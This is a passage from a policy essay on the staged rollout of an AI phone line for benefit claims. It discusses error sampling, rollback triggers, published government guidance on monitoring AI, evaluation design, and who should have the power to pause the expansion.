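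The staff then search the other samples for the same mistake and find two cases among the 400 in the random sample, neither involving an interpreter. About 150,000 people claim each year, so this rate suggests 750 underpaid claimants a year, though an estimate from two cases could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 2,700. The mistake also affects people outside the group where staff first found it, so sending only that group back to officials would have left most of the errors in place.

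Each month's delay to this move costs the department about £350,000 in savings. Once the department knows the cause, it can avoid a full stop by opening the system to claimants who do not need an interpreter and having an official confirm the rent and the period it covers. At two minutes for each of 12,500 monthly claims, these checks would cost £12,500 a month. The department should spend freely to find the cause quickly, because a full stop is the only safe response until then.

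The department changes the system to read back the rent and the period it covers, pays an interpreter to read the final record to the claimant, and repeats the test with 400 new people who need an interpreter. This time 12 are lost, and the step passes three months late. The closing date is also delayed by three months, but the department has not announced it, so nobody outside has planned around it. That is a good reason to send the notices only after the last move has passed.

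### What current guidance would change

Governments and auditors have published a good deal of advice on monitoring AI since 2025. Much of it supports a schedule like this one, and some would improve the schedule.

The 30-day measure is too slow for a sudden fault, so the schedule should also have a daily rule. For instance, if the share of callers who hang up partway through a task rises by half in a day, the previous version takes over until someone has found out why. *Statement 36* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI calls for systems to return automatically to the last stable version after a critical failure defined in advance, and for people to decide what to do about other failures. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends alerts when live results differ from those in testing, and fixed thresholds for bypassing the system.

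The CDDO's *Reference Operating Model*, for AI in the UK public sector, says teams should have rehearsed their criteria for going back to an earlier version. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* guidance tells police forces to map how stopping an AI system would affect other systems. For the phone line, a rehearsal would show that 56 officials could handle only a fifth of the original work after the closing date, too little to stand in for the AI system. The department would need an earlier version or a second supplier ready to take the calls.

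The schedule assumes that contacts will stay at 2 million a year, but the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns that easier access can increase legitimate demand, and that people using their own AI tools can send in more repeat or poor-quality submissions. If contacts grew by 10% and a tenth of the extra ones reached officials at 20 minutes each, the backstop would need about six more people. The National Audit Office also warns that minutes saved across many tasks rarely add up to large savings for the whole organisation, which is another reason to cut staff only on the basis of measured work.

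Each test needs an end date. The National Audit Office lists pilots that drift into live use without proper controls as a concern. The 2,000 people in the schedule could easily go on using the system after day 30 because nobody had told them to stop, so the department should set a date when they go back to dealing with officials unless the test has passed. US federal agencies face a similar problem. A pilot there can be exempt from the usual minimum safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration. A test with 2,000 people might qualify, but a rollout to a third of the country should not.

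**Another way to compare.** The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, favours random allocation, including of who gets access first, as the schedule does when it draws lots between areas. It also suggests giving everyone access and encouraging only a random half to use the system. Suppose encouragement raises use from 40% to 60% of callers, and losses from 3.0% to 3.4%. The extra 0.4 points come from the 20% who changed channel, so moving raised their risk of loss by

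0.4 / 0.2 = 2 percentage points

This test is easier to defend because nobody has to give up the phone. But it needs about 30,000 people in each half to detect so small a difference reliably, so the department would have to look for losses in its payment records instead of calling everyone. The UK government also advises evaluators to record which model they tested, because a retest can't be compared with the original without that record.

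The scoring system in the UK government's toolkit suits a phone line less well. It rates a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and a delay of more than 24 hours scores 5 for impact. In the example with 10,000 callers, 2.9% lost their payments. A team that treated 2.9% as the likelihood would score the risk at 5 out of 25, but a team that wrote the risk as "some callers will lose their payments" would rate it almost certain and score it at 25. A payment that arrives two days late also gets the same impact score as one that never arrives. The toolkit uses complaints as a measure of impact too, although stranded people often don't complain.

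The toolkit also lists making users responsible for checking the output as one way to address poor accuracy. That may be fair for a civil servant drafting a report, but a claimant who phones because she does not know the rules cannot check whether the system applied them correctly.

### Who can order a pause

The programme manager sees the results first and understands them best, but the manager's budget depends on the next step going ahead, and after two years of work a bad result can easily seem temporary. The UK government recommends that separate teams carry out the tests, to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon something already paid for. This protects the results from bias, but if the team can only report a bad result, someone else still has to act on it.

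The CDDO model calls for a single senior responsible owner, which keeps people from assuming that somebody else will stop the programme. But the owner is usually also accountable for the savings. Audit committees are more independent, and the National Audit Office encourages them to ask how an organisation will decide to stop, scale up or redesign a pilot, but they meet too rarely to make the decision themselves.

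Earlier changeovers relied heavily on goodwill. Ministers chaired the steering group for the television switchover programme, but according to the National Audit Office the group had no formal powers of direction over the organisations doing the work. The group did not need those powers, because the broadcasters' licences required the switch and the programme went well. The landline companies had no rule set in advance for when to pause, and they stopped their riskiest moves in December 2023 only after serious incidents.

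A better arrangement makes the expansion easy to stop and hard to restart. It stops automatically when a sample reaches its trigger. Supervisors on the phone line can also stop it for two working days if they see a pattern the measures don't capture. At £350,000 a month, a two-day pause costs about £33,000, so a few false alarms are affordable. The Australian government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene, but this knowledge is of little use unless operators also have the authority to act on it.

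Before restarting, the department needs evaluators outside the programme to confirm that the fault is gone and the group has passed a new test. Because these evaluators may be too cautious and do not bear the consequences of delay, the department's most senior official should be able to overrule them, but only in writing and with published reasons. Similarly, US agencies that waive a safeguard for a high-impact AI system already have to publish a summary of the waiver and the justification for it.

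People outside the department also need a way to start the process. The College of Policing advises police forces to have a way to escalate complaints about AI from both inside and outside the force. During the move to Universal Credit, a charity knew two months before the department introduced a fix that the new system was giving work requirements to people too ill to work. A rule requiring the department to check 400 claimants from the affected group within a month of receiving five similar cases from advisers would have made it look for the fault much sooner.
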